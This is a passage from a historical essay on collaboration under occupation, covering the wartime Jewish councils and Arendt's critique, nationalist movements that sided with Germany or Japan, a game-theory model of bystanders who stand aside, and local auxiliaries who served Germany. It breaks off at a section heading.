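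The Łódź ghetto survived until August 1944, when about 70,000 people still lived there and the Red Army was little more than a hundred kilometres away. The Germans then sent almost all of them to Auschwitz, including Rumkowski. *The Judenrat Dilemma* (2015), a chapter on the councils, reports that some survivors credited him with keeping the ghetto going two years longer than Warsaw's, and that several thousand people lived as a result. The gap was closer to fifteen months, or two years if counted from Warsaw's mass deportations of 1942. German officials who profited from the ghetto's workshops also helped delay its destruction.

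Adam Czerniaków headed the council in Warsaw, whose ghetto held more than 400,000 people. On 22 July 1942 the Germans ordered him to organise daily deportations. He killed himself the next day, leaving the words "The SS wants me to kill children with my own hands" (quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Warsaw Ghetto*). The deportation order appeared without his signature. By late September the Germans had sent about 265,000 people to Treblinka. Czerniaków avoided taking part in the deportations, but he gave the ghetto no public warning. Emanuel Ringelblum, who was secretly compiling an archive of ghetto life, called the suicide weak and thought Czerniaków should have urged resistance.

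By the end of 1941 German and Lithuanian killers had shot most of Vilna's Jews. Jacob Gens, the ghetto's police chief and later its head, tried to save the remaining 20,000 or so by bargaining. In October 1942 the Germans demanded 1,500 people from the nearby ghetto of Oszmiana, and Gens's policemen handed over about 400, most of them old. Gens gave money to the underground, but in July 1943 he helped hand over its commander, Itzhak Witenberg, to the Gestapo, which had demanded him by name. Witenberg died in custody. In September 1943 the Gestapo shot Gens, and the Germans emptied the ghetto.

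Ilya Mishkin headed the council in Minsk, and his only qualification was that he spoke German. He obeyed German orders in public and worked with the Communist underground from the first day. His council supplied partisans in the nearby forests with medicine and clothing and helped to smuggle some 7,000 people out of a ghetto of 84,000, according to the Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer, quoted in *The Judenrat Dilemma*. After the Germans killed Mishkin, his successor, Moshe Yaffe, continued his policy until July 1942, when the Germans killed him for warning an assembled crowd that it was about to be murdered.

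The Amsterdam council began in February 1941 under Abraham Asscher, a diamond merchant, and David Cohen, a professor of ancient history. When deportations started in July 1942, it urged people to obey the summonses and handed out thousands of temporary exemptions, many to its own staff. In May 1943 the Germans told it to choose 7,000 of these employees for deportation, and it drew up the list. That September the Germans deported the remaining staff and both chairmen, who survived the war.

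### The premises of the argument

Council leaders who handed people over often defended themselves by saying that they had chosen the lesser evil. The full argument needs five premises:

1. The occupier will carry out his measure whether or not we help.
2. If we refuse, he will carry it out more cruelly or punish everybody.
3. If we help, we can protect some people who would otherwise suffer.
4. Those people will remain safe.
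5. Protecting them justifies what we do to the others.

Refusing to cooperate often did make things worse. In November 1941 the head of Vienna's Jewish community, Josef Löwenherz, refused to let his staff help round up people who had not reported for deportation. The Nazis recruited thugs, who carried out the round-ups brutally, and Löwenherz gave way so that "decent" men could take over. His men kept their own exemptions from deportation only if they filled their quotas, so the people they caught did not regard them as decent. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum records that the Germans killed Joseph Parnes in Lvov because he would not hand over Jews for a forced-labour camp. They then appointed someone else in his place.

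The argument assumes that people will remain safe, which depends on what the occupier wants. Galopin's committee in Brussels and Pétain's defenders used much the same argument, and there the assumption could at least be true, because Germany wanted Belgian steel and French policemen and had no plan to kill every Belgian or Frenchman. Vienna's Jewish leaders could also rely on this assumption at first. Some 128,000 of Austria's 180,000 Jews emigrated before the autumn of 1941, many with the community's help. When the Nazis banned emigration, the community's leaders went on cooperating in the same way, although they no longer had anywhere to send the people they protected.

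Once an occupier intends to kill everyone, cooperation can only gain time. Whether this saves more lives than refusing depends on how likely liberation is and how many people could escape. Suppose the Germans demand 2,000 people from a ghetto of 10,000. If the council refuses, they kill everyone except the share *e* who manage to escape. If it complies, the other 8,000 live only if liberation comes before the later demands, which has a chance *p*. On average, complying saves more people if 8,000*p* > 10,000*e*, or *p* > 1.25*e*. The chance of timely liberation would therefore have to be above 6.25 percent if 5 percent of the ghetto could escape, and above 62.5 percent if half could.

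Mass breakouts were rare, but one from Łachwa, a ghetto near Pinsk, suggests that few people survived them. When the Germans came in September 1942, its roughly 2,000 inhabitants rushed the fence. A few hundred reached the forest and marshes, and about ninety, or 4.5 percent, are thought to have survived the war. With odds this low, an official who knew exactly what the Germans intended might still have complied. This reasoning leaves out the Minsk policy of complying in public while helping people to leave, which was better than either compliance or a breakout but required partisans nearby. It also treats the 2,000 people as a number to subtract, although compliance would take from each of them a roughly 5 percent chance of surviving.

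### Arendt's charge

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on Adolf Eichmann's 1961 trial, wrote in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that Jewish leaders almost everywhere had cooperated with the Nazis in some way. She argued that if the Jews had been "unorganized and leaderless", there would have been chaos and misery but far fewer than four and a half to six million dead. Eichmann had called Jewish cooperation the cornerstone of his work, but he was on trial for his life and had reason to spread the responsibility.

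Arendt took her numbers from two sources. Pinchas Freudiger, a former member of the Budapest council, told the court that half of those who fled had been caught and killed. He was defending the council, which had not told people to flee. Arendt pointed out that 99 percent of those who stayed had died, and concluded that about half the victims could have saved themselves by ignoring the councils.

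She thought figures from the Dutch historian Loe de Jong supported this. Of 103,000 Jews whom the Germans deported from the Netherlands to the death camps, 519 returned. Of the 20,000 to 25,000 who went into hiding, about 10,000 survived, or 40 to 50 percent. But those who hid often had money or non-Jewish friends, and too few Dutch families were willing to take in five times as many people. The comparison still gives her argument some support, because if all 103,000 had tried to hide and only one in ten had succeeded, about 10,000 more people would have lived.

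It is harder to say how many would have hidden if the council had never existed. Dutch clerks had already registered the Jews, and by autumn 1942 Amsterdam policemen were taking people from their homes. The council probably did the most harm in the first weeks of the deportations, when the Germans still relied on people to answer a summons and the council's advice influenced whether they did.

Arendt also made moral objections that did not depend on the death toll. *A book never written* (Boers, 2018), a study of the controversy, identifies four: that leaders had actively cooperated when they could merely have complied, that they had abused their power to decide who went first, that they had concealed what they knew, and that they had accepted the Nazis' privileged categories of Jews. The worst case of concealment was in Theresienstadt, a ghetto near Prague, where Rabbi Leo Baeck kept the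 truth about Auschwitz to himself because he thought people would suffer more if they expected to be gassed. Some people then volunteered for the transports to Auschwitz.

Jacob Robinson, who had assisted the prosecution, compared the councils to a shopkeeper who surrenders his shop to an armed robber. Arendt replied that this was the worst thing anyone could say about them, because the lives they surrendered were not their own. She believed that the leaders could have chosen to do nothing, and that a man needed only to say he was a simple Jew and wanted to be nothing more. This was false in the many Polish towns where the Germans shot men for refusing. It was closer to the truth in Amsterdam, where Lodewijk Visser, the dismissed president of the Dutch Supreme Court, openly opposed the council's policy and argued that Jews should deal only with Dutch authorities. He died of natural causes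 in February 1942, before the deportations began.

### Replies to Arendt

Trunk's book appeared in 1972, after years of polemics. He sent questionnaires to survivors and used what remained of the ghetto archives. He found that the councils had behaved too differently from one another for any general accusation to hold. He also concluded that they had little effect on the final outcome, because the Germans had the force to kill with or without them. But his evidence suggests that the councils influenced who died first, since the educated and well connected often escaped the early transports.

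Bauer places most councils between Łódź and Minsk in how far they yielded. Since all of them failed, he proposes to judge them by whether they tried to protect the whole community even after they knew the situation was hopeless. This is a fairer way to judge the people, but it cannot settle Arendt's factual claim, because a council with good intentions could still have made the killing easier. The historian Raul Hilberg, whose research Arendt used, argued that even the hospitals did so, because they healed sick people whom the Germans then used as labourers and killed. He attributed the leaders' behaviour to centuries in which compliance had often helped Jews to survive. Arendt's critics seldom noticed that he was describing a misjudgment, while she saw a moral collapse.

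The historian Dan Diner examines why the councils misjudged the Nazis. They assumed that a country at war would not kill workers it needed, so they tried to make the ghettos useful. The assumption was reasonable, but it led them to assist people for whom killing Jews was more important than using their labor. In Diner's view, the councils' experience therefore shows that Nazi policy defied the ordinary self-interest on which any bargain depends, which is hard to see from the German side. Łódź fits his account imperfectly, because the ghetto's usefulness kept tens of thousands of people alive for two years, though it did not save most of them in the end.

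### Killing without councils

The most common reply to Arendt, which Boers found reviewers repeating in three countries, was that much of the occupied Soviet Union had no councils, yet just as large a share of the Jews there died. At Babi Yar, a ravine on the edge of Kyiv, the Germans shot 33,771 people in two days in September 1941. They had put up posters telling Jews to assemble, and no council had drawn up a list. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general who served in the region, said after the war that the Jews' lack of organisation had made the killing easier.

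This refutes the claim that the Germans could not have murdered millions of people without Jewish leaders, but it doesn't show that councils made no difference elsewhere. In Kyiv the killers could shoot people within walking distance of their homes, a few days after arriving, with soldiers and local police to help. In Amsterdam they had to find people in a city with many places to hide, send them by train across Europe, and do so for more than a year without causing panic or strikes. Lists and reassurance were more useful in Amsterdam. The Germans also wanted councils to help maintain order and supply labour among those still alive, since they could not kill everyone at once.

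### The western councils

The Netherlands, Belgium and France all had central Jewish organisations that the Germans had demanded, yet the death rate among Jews in the Netherlands was nearly twice Belgium's and three times France's. The existence of these councils therefore cannot explain the difference, though their actions might explain part of it.

Laurien Vastenhout compares the three organisations in *Between Community and Collaboration* (2022). She stresses rivalries among German agencies and the leaders' standing among the Jews they represented, and rejects the idea that the Germans simply copied one model from country to country. Asscher and Cohen were prominent men who ran a large, centralised body and expected people to follow them. The Belgian and French organisations had less authority over their largely immigrant populations, and some of their staff used their legal posts as cover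 for hiding children and supplying false papers.

Operating legally could also be deadly in France. The French organisation kept children in registered homes around Paris, and in July 1944, a month before the city's liberation, the Germans took more than 200 of the children and sent them to Auschwitz.

Other explanations do not involve the councils. The Germans had far more policemen per inhabitant in the Netherlands, and the SS faced fewer constraints there. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller emphasise timing. In the Netherlands, large networks for hiding people developed mostly in 1943, after most of the deportation trains had left. In Belgium, Jewish Communists and their allies had founded a rescue committee by September 1942. Distrust of official notices may have helped Jewish immigrants in Belgium, but in France foreign Jews were much more likely to be deported than Jewish citizens,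 because Vichy had agreed to hand them over.

Comparisons within one country are more informative because the central council was the same. The Germans deported about two-thirds of Antwerp's Jews and slightly more than a third of those in Brussels. Antwerp's city police had helped with the round-ups, so local policemen seem to have mattered more than the council. But the case of Enschede, a Dutch textile town, supports Arendt's argument. Its local council ignored Amsterdam's advice and told people to hide, a Protestant pastor found them places, and about 500 of 1,300 survived, or 38 percent, compared with about 25 percent nationally. The town's Jews had also had an early warning, since the Germans had sent about a hundred of their men to the Mauthausen camp in 1941, where they soon died. One town is not much evidence, but it suggests that other Dutch councils could have saved more people.

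### What people could choose

The political scientist Evgeny Finkel compares Minsk, Kraków and Białystok in *Ordinary Jews* (2017). He distinguishes leaders who cooperated, working openly with the Germans to keep the community alive, from those who collaborated for their own benefit at its expense. In Kraków, the first chairman went to prison for trying to bribe officials to let more Jews stay in the city. His successor failed to satisfy the Germans during the deportations of June 1942, so they deported him too. They then installed Dawid Gutter, who did what they wanted. If the Germans kept removing leaders who protected people, we can infer little from the men in office at the end about those who first agreed to serve.

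In Białystok, Efraim Barasz relied on factory work and kept in touch with the underground. The ghetto lasted until August 1943, when the Germans deported most of its remaining 30,000 people despite an armed revolt.

Finkel attributes much of ordinary Jews' behavior under the occupation to prewar politics. After two decades of Soviet rule, many Jews in Minsk had non-Jewish friends and colleagues who might help them escape. Jews in Białystok had lived more among themselves and were more likely to stay in the ghetto. The same instruction to flee would therefore have saved fewer people in Białystok than in Minsk, whatever the Białystok council did.

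### Handing over one person to save the rest

Jewish law had addressed this choice long before 1939. The Tosefta, an early rabbinic text, describes a group whose enemies threaten to kill everyone unless it hands over one member to be killed. The group must refuse, even if all of them die. If the enemies name a particular person, the group may hand him over, as a besieged town in the Bible gave up the rebel Sheba. Two later rabbis disagreed about whether the named person must also deserve death, as Sheba did. The medieval philosopher Maimonides held that the person must deserve it.

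The rule forbids a group to choose which of its members die, and the Germans required the councils to make that choice. Rumkowski's bargain broke the rule because the Germans had specified categories of people and a number, but no names. Witenberg's case is less clear because they demanded him by name, but on Maimonides's view Gens still had no right to give him up, since fighting the Germans was hardly a crime that deserved death.

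The Tosefta also records an opinion that a group may hand over someone who would die in any case. This exception depends on the others being saved, so it does not excuse the councils once the Germans had decided to kill all the Jews, even though the people handed over were already meant to die.

Rabbis in the ghettos disagreed about whether Jewish leaders could comply with German orders to save part of the community. In Vilna they told Gens that he could not select people for the Germans. In Kovno in October 1941, the council asked the chief rabbi, Abraham Shapiro, whether to pass on an order for the whole ghetto to assemble. After studying his books overnight, he answered that if obeying might save some of the community, its leaders must find the courage to obey. The Germans shot about 9,200 of those who assembled.

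Several philosophers have recently asked when collaboration is wrong, and Digeser cites Frances Kamm on whether it is ever acceptable. Lepora and Goodin treat a collaborator as someone who follows another's wrongful plan, but they allow that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do. In their account, blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the person contributed to it, and whether he shared its purpose. He is less to blame to the extent that he lacked freedom or knowledge. A council member who typed a list in 1942 contributed to an enormous wrong, but he shared none of its purpose and often acted under threat of death. He would deserve more blame if he knew what the trains were for and hid it, because he would have denied others the chance to decide for themselves.

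Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, called the position of such people a "gray zone", in which a murderous system makes its victims resemble it. The literary scholar Lawrence Langer wrote of "choiceless choices", where every option was a catastrophe. After the war, courts in Vienna made little allowance for this. They tried Wilhelm Reisz and Oscar Reich, two Jews who had served the Nazis zealously under threat of death. Reisz was sentenced to fifteen years in prison and hanged himself, and Reich was executed. Their Nazi superiors, who had not faced that threat, received much lighter sentences.

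## Groups that sided with the invader and groups that stood aside

The Germans offered Jewish leaders nothing for their help except time, but they courted other groups in the countries they conquered. Some of these groups saw the invader as an ally against the state they lived in, as the Totonacs had when they joined Cortés against the Aztec Empire, which ruled them. Others stayed out of the fight because the invader seemed to be targeting somebody else. In either case, an invader needs fewer soldiers because his victims don't fight him together.

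### Nationalists who looked to the invader for a state

The table compares six movements that sought a state, or at least more power for their people, with German or Japanese help. The figures for Croatia, India and Burma are rounded estimates common in general histories.

| Movement | What the invader offered | What he delivered | How many joined | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish VNV | More Flemish influence in Belgium, but no state | Posts as mayors and officials; release of most Flemish prisoners of war | 25,000 before the war, 50,000 at its peak | Belgian courts convicted its leaders |
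| Breton separatists | Hints of a Breton state in 1940 | A tolerated party and some radio time in Breton | 66 in their armed unit | The unit retreated with the Germans in August 1944 |
| Croatian Ustaše | A state, after a larger party had refused | A client state that included Bosnia but lost much of the coast to Italy | 2,000 sworn members in Yugoslavia before the invasion, tens of thousands under arms later | The state collapsed in May 1945, and Yugoslav Partisans killed tens of thousands of people who had fled with its army |
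| Ukrainian OUN | Military training, but no state | Arrests | About 20,000 in 1939, before it split | Its larger faction formed an insurgent army, which Soviet forces had crushed by the early 1950s |
| Indian National Army | Help in ending British rule | Recognition of a government in exile | About 40,000 | It surrendered in 1945 |
| Aung San's Burmese army | Independence | Independence in name, August 1943 | 10,000 to 20,000 in 1942, about 10,000 in 1945 | It turned on the Japanese in March 1945 |

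The VNV, a Flemish nationalist party, offered to collaborate with the Germans in 1940 after promising to resist them. It wanted to abolish Belgium and create a Greater Netherlands, and according to the Belgian war-studies centre CegeSoma it won about one Flemish vote in eight before the war. One of its 1939 election leaflets promised that its members would form a living wall if Hitler tried to set foot in the country. On 14 May 1940, four days after the German invasion began, Flemish nationalist members of parliament agreed that there must be "no second activism", meaning no repeat of the collaboration of the First World War. *Collaboratie*, an entry in an encyclopedia of the Flemish movement, cites post-war testimony that the party's leader, Staf De Clercq, was among them. The next day the Germans broke through at Sedan. On 3 June De Clercq put his party and its "30,000 male members" at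 the disposal of the German military administration, although the party seems to have had fewer members than that.

The witnesses had good reason to stress their early reluctance. Still, if they were right, the likely winner changed in those three weeks while De Clercq's convictions stayed the same. He may also have known what the Germans intended. The historian Bruno De Wever describes in *Greep naar de macht* how German officials told Flemish leaders in late May that they wanted a larger Flemish presence in the economy.

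Germany dropped the idea of a separate Breton state after deciding to work with Vichy. A few separatists later formed the Bezen Perrot, an armed unit for the SS, under Célestin Lainé. In *Bezen Perrot*, Leach (2008) attributes the motives of its leading members to Celtic nationalism, a view that challenges much French writing on the subject. According to Ouest-France (2024), only 66 people ever served in the unit. It took its name from a Catholic priest whom the Resistance had murdered, although Lainé despised Catholicism and had founded his own religion. Stradling recounts Lainé's later escape to Ireland in *The Breton Collaborators and the Welsh Llenorion*.

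The Ustaše, a small Croatian fascist movement, got their state because Germany was breaking up Yugoslavia and needed somebody to run a large part of it. Germany's first choice was Vladko Maček, whose Peasant Party had the support of most Croatian voters. When he refused, the Germans let the Ustaše proclaim a Croatian state on 10 April 1941. Their leader, Ante Pavelić, had spent years in exile in Italy. The new government murdered more than 300,000 Serbs and most of the country's Jews and Roma, and the resulting revolt tied down German and Italian troops for the rest of the war.

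### The declaration in Lviv

The Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) split in 1940, and Stepan Bandera led one faction. On the evening of 30 June 1941, the day German troops entered Lviv, Yaroslav Stetsko of Bandera's faction told a meeting of 50 to 200 people that a Ukrainian state now existed and would cooperate with Germany.

No German authority had agreed to the proclamation of Ukrainian statehood. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Proclamation of Ukrainian statehood, 1941*, Bandera's followers hoped to present Germany with an accomplished fact or, if Germany turned against Ukraine, to give people something to rally around. People could easily believe that the Germans approved, because a battalion of OUN volunteers in German uniform had led the German army into Lviv, a German officer greeted the meeting, and the OUN controlled Lviv radio for about three days. The head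 of the Greek Catholic Church, Andrei Sheptytsky, blessed the new government but later withdrew his blessing. Much of the city's Ukrainian leadership refused to take part, partly because nobody knew what Germany planned for Ukraine.

The Germans took Stetsko to Berlin on 12 July but did not begin mass arrests of Bandera's followers until mid-September, when they already occupied most of the country. Until then, they lost nothing by letting Ukrainians believe in an alliance. By one estimate, they had imprisoned or killed four-fifths of the faction's leaders within two years.

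These arrests later helped the OUN's supporters present it as a victim of the Nazis. But on the day of the declaration, its militia seized Jews in the streets and took them to the city's prisons, where militiamen, German soldiers and other locals beat many of them to death. Rossoliński-Liebe writes in *The Act of 30 June 1941, and its 2011 Commemoration in Ukraine* that perhaps 4,000 Jews were dead by 2 July. He adds that Stetsko wrote to Hitler, Mussolini, Franco and Pavelić in those days to ask for recognition, and that he and Bandera worked with the Germans again after their release in September 1944. The encyclopedia article leaves out the pogrom. Germany and Bandera's faction quarrelled over who would rule Ukraine, and Hitler had never intended to let Ukrainians rule it, since he wanted the land for German settlers.

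### Bose and Aung San

Japan captured tens of thousands of Indian soldiers of the British army when it took Malaya and Singapore, and many of them joined a new Indian National Army. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of the Indian National Congress, took command in 1943. Japan recognised the government he set up and formally gave it the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, but the Japanese navy went on running them. Bose's soldiers fought beside the Japanese in the failed invasion of north-eastern India in 1944. Bose died after an air crash in August 1945. The British tried and convicted three of his officers in Delhi that winter, but released them because the public outcry was so great.

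Aung San and a group of young nationalists trained under the Japanese and entered Burma with them in 1942. Japan soon reduced his army to a few thousand men. It granted Burma independence the following year, but kept its troops there and held the real power. On 27 March 1945, with the British advancing on Rangoon, Aung San's army attacked the Japanese. Some British officials wanted to try him for the murder of a village headman, but their commander, Lord Mountbatten, preferred to have his help. A rival had Aung San assassinated in July 1947, less than six months before Burma became independent from Britain.

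Aung San did better than the others largely because he could still change sides. Bandera had nobody else to turn to, since the Soviet Union would have shot him. Germany did not need Lainé as long as it had Vichy's cooperation. An invader had little reason to keep promises to a movement that could not change sides, or to reward a small one if he wanted its land or could get more from the existing state.

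### One people on both sides

None of these movements had the support of its whole people. About 2.5 million Indians volunteered for the British army during the war, roughly sixty times the number who served under Bose. Several million Ukrainians fought in the Red Army.

Kalyvas (2008), in *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, criticises researchers for treating an ethnic group as a single actor whose loyalties stay the same throughout a war. People often join organisations hostile to their own group, which he calls ethnic defection. He argues that the best predictors are how much territory each side controls and how violent the insurgents have been.

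Kalyvas stresses the demand for collaborators as well as the supply. If rebels who claim to represent a minority kill a man they wrongly suspect of informing, his brother may want revenge, but he can't easily take it unless the army gives him a weapon and can protect his family. An army that wants defectors also needs an organisation to recruit and manage them. Without one, it can make little use of resentful villagers, however many there are. *Militias as a Tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, which studies Iraq and Sudan, goes further and argues that governments often create militias to bring about defection, whereas earlier work treated militias as a result of it.

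Staniland (2012) argues in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that when insurgent factions of the same ethnic group start killing each other, the losing faction may turn to the state to survive. He developed the theory from Sunni insurgents in Iraq who changed sides and examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. His explanation is compatible with Kalyvas's account, because the losing faction also needs a state that is able and willing to take it in.

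Control of territory explains quite well how many Indians joined each side. Britain ruled India and could recruit there, while Japan could recruit only Indian prisoners and Indians living in Malaya and Burma. But control can't explain why some prisoners joined Bose while others in the same camps refused, at the risk of harsher treatment.

In Croatia, Pavelić's movement claimed to represent Croats but quickly lost many of them in Dalmatia, who joined the Communist-led Partisans after he gave their towns to Italy. They were not ethnic defectors in Kalyvas's sense, since the Partisans recruited from every nationality and were not hostile to Croats. Even so, anyone who predicted their allegiance from their nationality would have been wrong.

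### When the first attack seems to concern someone else

A group may stand aside even if it has no quarrel with its own state. When Danish police interned Communists in June 1941, other Danes could reasonably think that the internments would stop there, and most of them were right for two years.

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a bystander will stand aside while someone else is attacked. The title comes from the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who described how he had not spoken out for socialists, trade unionists or Jews, and had nobody left to speak for him when the Nazis came for him. The bystander in the model is rational and would fight if she knew that she was next, but she can't tell whether the attacker has a particular reason to want the first victim or is starting a wider campaign.

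The model has an attacker and two possible victims, V1 and V2. Everyone knows that the attacker values V1 at least as much as V2, but only he knows how much he values each.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b*1, *b*2 | What the attacker gains by conquering V1 and V2, each between 0 and 1 | Only the attacker knows |
| *c* | The attacker's cost for each victim he attacks | 0.5 or 0.2 |
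| ℓ | What a victim loses if conquered | 10 |
| *d* | What a victim loses by fighting, whoever wins | 2 |
| *p*1 | The attacker's chance of beating one victim who fights alone | 0.9 |
| *p*2 | His chance of beating both if they fight together | 0.3 |

The attacker first decides whether to attack V1, who then surrenders or fights. If V1 fights, V2 sees this and either joins the fight or stays out. Unless the two have fought together, the attacker can then turn on V2, who has to face him alone.

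A victim who surrenders loses 10. If she fights alone, she loses 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11 on average, but if the victims fight together, each loses 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5 on average. V1 will therefore fight only if she expects V2 to join.

If V2 joins, she loses 5 on average. If she stays out, she loses 10 times the probability that she is next. She therefore does best to stay out if that probability is at most one half. In general, the threshold is

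κ = *p*2 + *d*/ℓ,

which here is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

V2 has to estimate this probability from the attack on V1. Suppose the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and V1 is whichever victim is worth more to him. If he expects V1 to surrender, he attacks whenever *b*1 is at least *c*, which has a probability of 1 − *c*². He then attacks V2 if *b*2 is also at least *c*, which has a probability of (1 − *c*)². Once he has attacked V1, the probability that he will attack V2 is the second figure divided by the first, or (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

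When the cost is 0.5, this is one third. V2 would lose about 3.3 on average by staying out and 5 by joining, so she stays out. V1 therefore surrenders, and the attacker can take his victims one at a time.

United resistance is also an equilibrium at this cost. If everyone expects V2 to join, V1 will fight. The most the attacker could then expect to win is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, for a total cost of 1, so he doesn't attack. The outcome depends on what the victims expect of each other. In a third equilibrium, the attacker can't be sure whether the victims will unite, and he sometimes attacks and finds that they do. Che and colleagues suggest that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was such a case.

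When the cost is 0.2, the probability that V2 is next rises to two thirds. She would now lose about 6.7 on average by staying out, so she joins and V1 fights. Dividing the victims therefore cannot work.

### Why costlier aggression can divide more easily

If attacking is easy, even an attacker who only modestly wants both victims will do it, so the attack on V1 is a warning to V2. If attacking is difficult, only someone who badly wants V1 will do it, so V2 has more reason to think that V1 is a special case. The table continues the example, assuming that the victims divide whenever division is an equilibrium.

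| Cost of each attack | Probability that V2 is next if V1 surrenders | Victims' response | Chance of an attack on V1 | Chance that V2 is attacked or joins the fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 67% | Fight together | 22% | 22% |
| 0.30 | 54% | Fight together | 0% | 0% |
| 0.34 | 49% | Surrender separately | 88% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 33% | Surrender separately | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 11% | Surrender separately | 36% | 4% |

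Raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.3 prevents every attack, because a united defence would make attacking unprofitable. Raising it slightly further, to one third, makes an attack very likely, because the probability that V2 is next falls to her threshold of one half. She can then stay out, and the attacker no longer has to fear a war against both. Above one third, higher costs deter attacks again.

Che and colleagues count damage to an attacker's reputation as part of the attacker's cost. When an act of aggression breaks a strong norm, others may assume that the aggressor had an exceptional reason for it. Hitler presented the remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 as a particular claim, and Russia did the same with the annexation of Crimea in 2014. If the victims still expected each other to fight, there would be no attack at any cost above 0.3, so the jump in the table is not a reason to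 want a lower cost of aggression.

An attacker can also divide his victims by making their fates look unconnected. Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader of post-war Hungary, used what he called "salami tactics", removing his opponents slice by slice while each remaining group could hope it was safe. In the model, the two victims are harder to divide when the attacker's gains from them are more closely related.

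A treaty can help either the attacker or his victims, V1 and V2. Suppose that, at a cost of 0.2, V2 signs a neutrality pact with the attacker that sets a penalty of 0.2 for him if he attacks her and for her if she helps V1. The probability that she is attacked next falls from 67 to 37.5 percent, and she stays out. The chance of an attack on V1 rises from 22 to 96 percent. V2's chance of being drawn into war also rises, from 22 to 36 percent, even though the pact penalizes an attack on her. Che and colleagues compare such a treaty to the German–Soviet pact of 1939. A defence pact between the victims has the opposite effect. At a cost of 0.5, V2 would join the fight if the penalty for breaking her promise to V1 exceeded about 1.7.

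Protection from others can also have a downside, because if V2 expects allies to come to its aid later, it can more safely leave V1 to fight alone. Some bystanders believe that neutrality itself will protect them. The Dutch had kept out of the First World War by staying neutral and hoped to do so again, until Germany invaded in May 1940.

### What the model leaves out

V2 can help V1 or stay out, but she can't join the attacker. The model therefore can't represent De Clercq or Pavelić, who saw an opportunity in the attack on their own state. It also treats each victim as one person making one decision, which is the assumption Kalyvas criticises in research on ethnic groups. If V2 were an actual country, some of its people might fight, some might wait, and some might offer to help the attacker.

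In the model, the attacker also doesn't grow stronger by conquering V1. But Germany took large stocks of weapons when it occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, and Czech tanks equipped several of the divisions that invaded France the next year. Such gains gave bystanders a further reason to resist early. On the other hand, V2 doesn't grow stronger by waiting either, whereas some historians argue that Britain made concessions to Hitler mainly to buy time to rearm.

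The model assumes that a bystander cares only about her own safety. It therefore predicts that the Danes who ferried Jews to Sweden in October 1943 would have stayed at home, since they had little reason to think that the Germans would deport them next. The model also leaves out hatred, though some of the people who stood by or joined in at Lviv wanted the victims gone.

Che and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical cases but do not test it on them. A test would be hard because nobody can measure how a bystander in 1938 judged her chances. They also assume that the attacker knows from the start which victims are worth attacking. When the Germans began to set up Jewish councils in 1939, they had probably not yet decided to murder the people the councils represented, so even a bystander who had read their secret orders would have underestimated the danger.

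## Armed auxiliaries and volunteers

Auxiliaries are local people who serve an occupier in armed or uniformed units, doing some of its work rather than just staying out of the war. Germany raised them in most of the countries it occupied, and Japan's client governments in China had whole armies. *A Theory of Irregular War I* reports that occupiers frequently get more volunteers than they have places for. When the French formed a militia in Calabria in 1806, many volunteers wanted to settle a vendetta with relatives who lived nearby.

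### Why occupiers arm local people

The simplest reason for recruiting local people was a shortage of soldiers. Germany invaded the Soviet Union with 3 million men, and its strength in the east later fell to about 2.5 million, according to HistoryNet. Using Russians for jobs such as driving supply carts freed German soldiers to fight.

Local men also speak the language, know the residents and stay in the village when a patrol leaves. Kalyvas therefore treats militias more as a way of ruling a population than of fighting. In Guatemala, about a million rural people were serving in the army's civil patrols by 1985, and their main task was to inform on neighbours who sympathised with the guerrillas.

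Armed locals know everybody, but they also have enemies. In the Kurdish village of Ugrak, the Turkish state armed one family, the Guclus, and soon nobody with another surname lived there. Militias can also push people to join the other side. During his captivity, the BBC correspondent Kenneth Matthews saw new men arriving in the Greek rebels' camps and had no doubt that the violence of right-wing bands had driven them there.

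### How many served Germany

The table gives strengths for the main German cases. The figure for the Hiwis (from *Hilfswillige*, "those willing to help"), who worked inside German army units, comes from WW2 Today's *Soviet Infantryman on the Eastern Front*. The figure for the Milice comes from Far Outliers' *The Vichy Milice* (2008), an extract from a history of the period. The other figures are rounded estimates common in general histories.

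| Force | Strength | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hiwis | 600,000 | 1944 |
| Auxiliary police in occupied Soviet territory | about 300,000 | end of 1942 |
| Waffen-SS men from outside Germany | about 500,000, some 300,000 of them ethnic Germans | whole war |
| Vlasov's army | about 50,000 | spring 1945 |
| French Milice | 35,000, a quarter of them in its full-time armed branch | summer 1944 |
| Greek Security Battalions | about 20,000 | summer 1944 |

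These figures can't simply be added up, because some are peaks and one is a total for the whole war, and because men moved between units. Many of the men were not volunteers. The Germans drafted most of the Latvians and Estonians who served in the Waffen-SS.

Volunteers from western Europe were few at first. According to Stahel in *Joining Hitler's Crusade*, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Belgium and France had provided a total of about 13,200 men by about January 1942, or one inhabitant in 4,900. The rate was about one in 1,600 in Denmark and one in 20,000 in France. This gap reflects SS recruitment policy as well as enthusiasm for Germany, since the SS wanted "Germanic" recruits such as Danes and Dutchmen and left the French to the regular army.

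Kalyvas cites a 1972 book for the claim that more than a million Soviet citizens fought on the German side. Later research supports a figure of that size. According to HistoryNet's summary of work by the German historian Rolf-Dieter Müller, the number of foreigners on the German side in the east rose from one million in June 1941 to two million, and former Soviet soldiers and citizens made up the great majority of the newcomers. This suggests that somewhat under a million Soviet citizens served at one time, and more over the whole war, since many died or deserted. Other modern estimates run from about 800,000 to well over a million. Many of those counted cooked, dug, drove or looked after horses rather than fought.

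For decades Soviet historians did little to improve these figures. According to a chapter summary in Stahel's volume, they did not treat collaboration as a question and presented the men in these units as criminals and nationalists.

### Arming people whom the occupier does not trust

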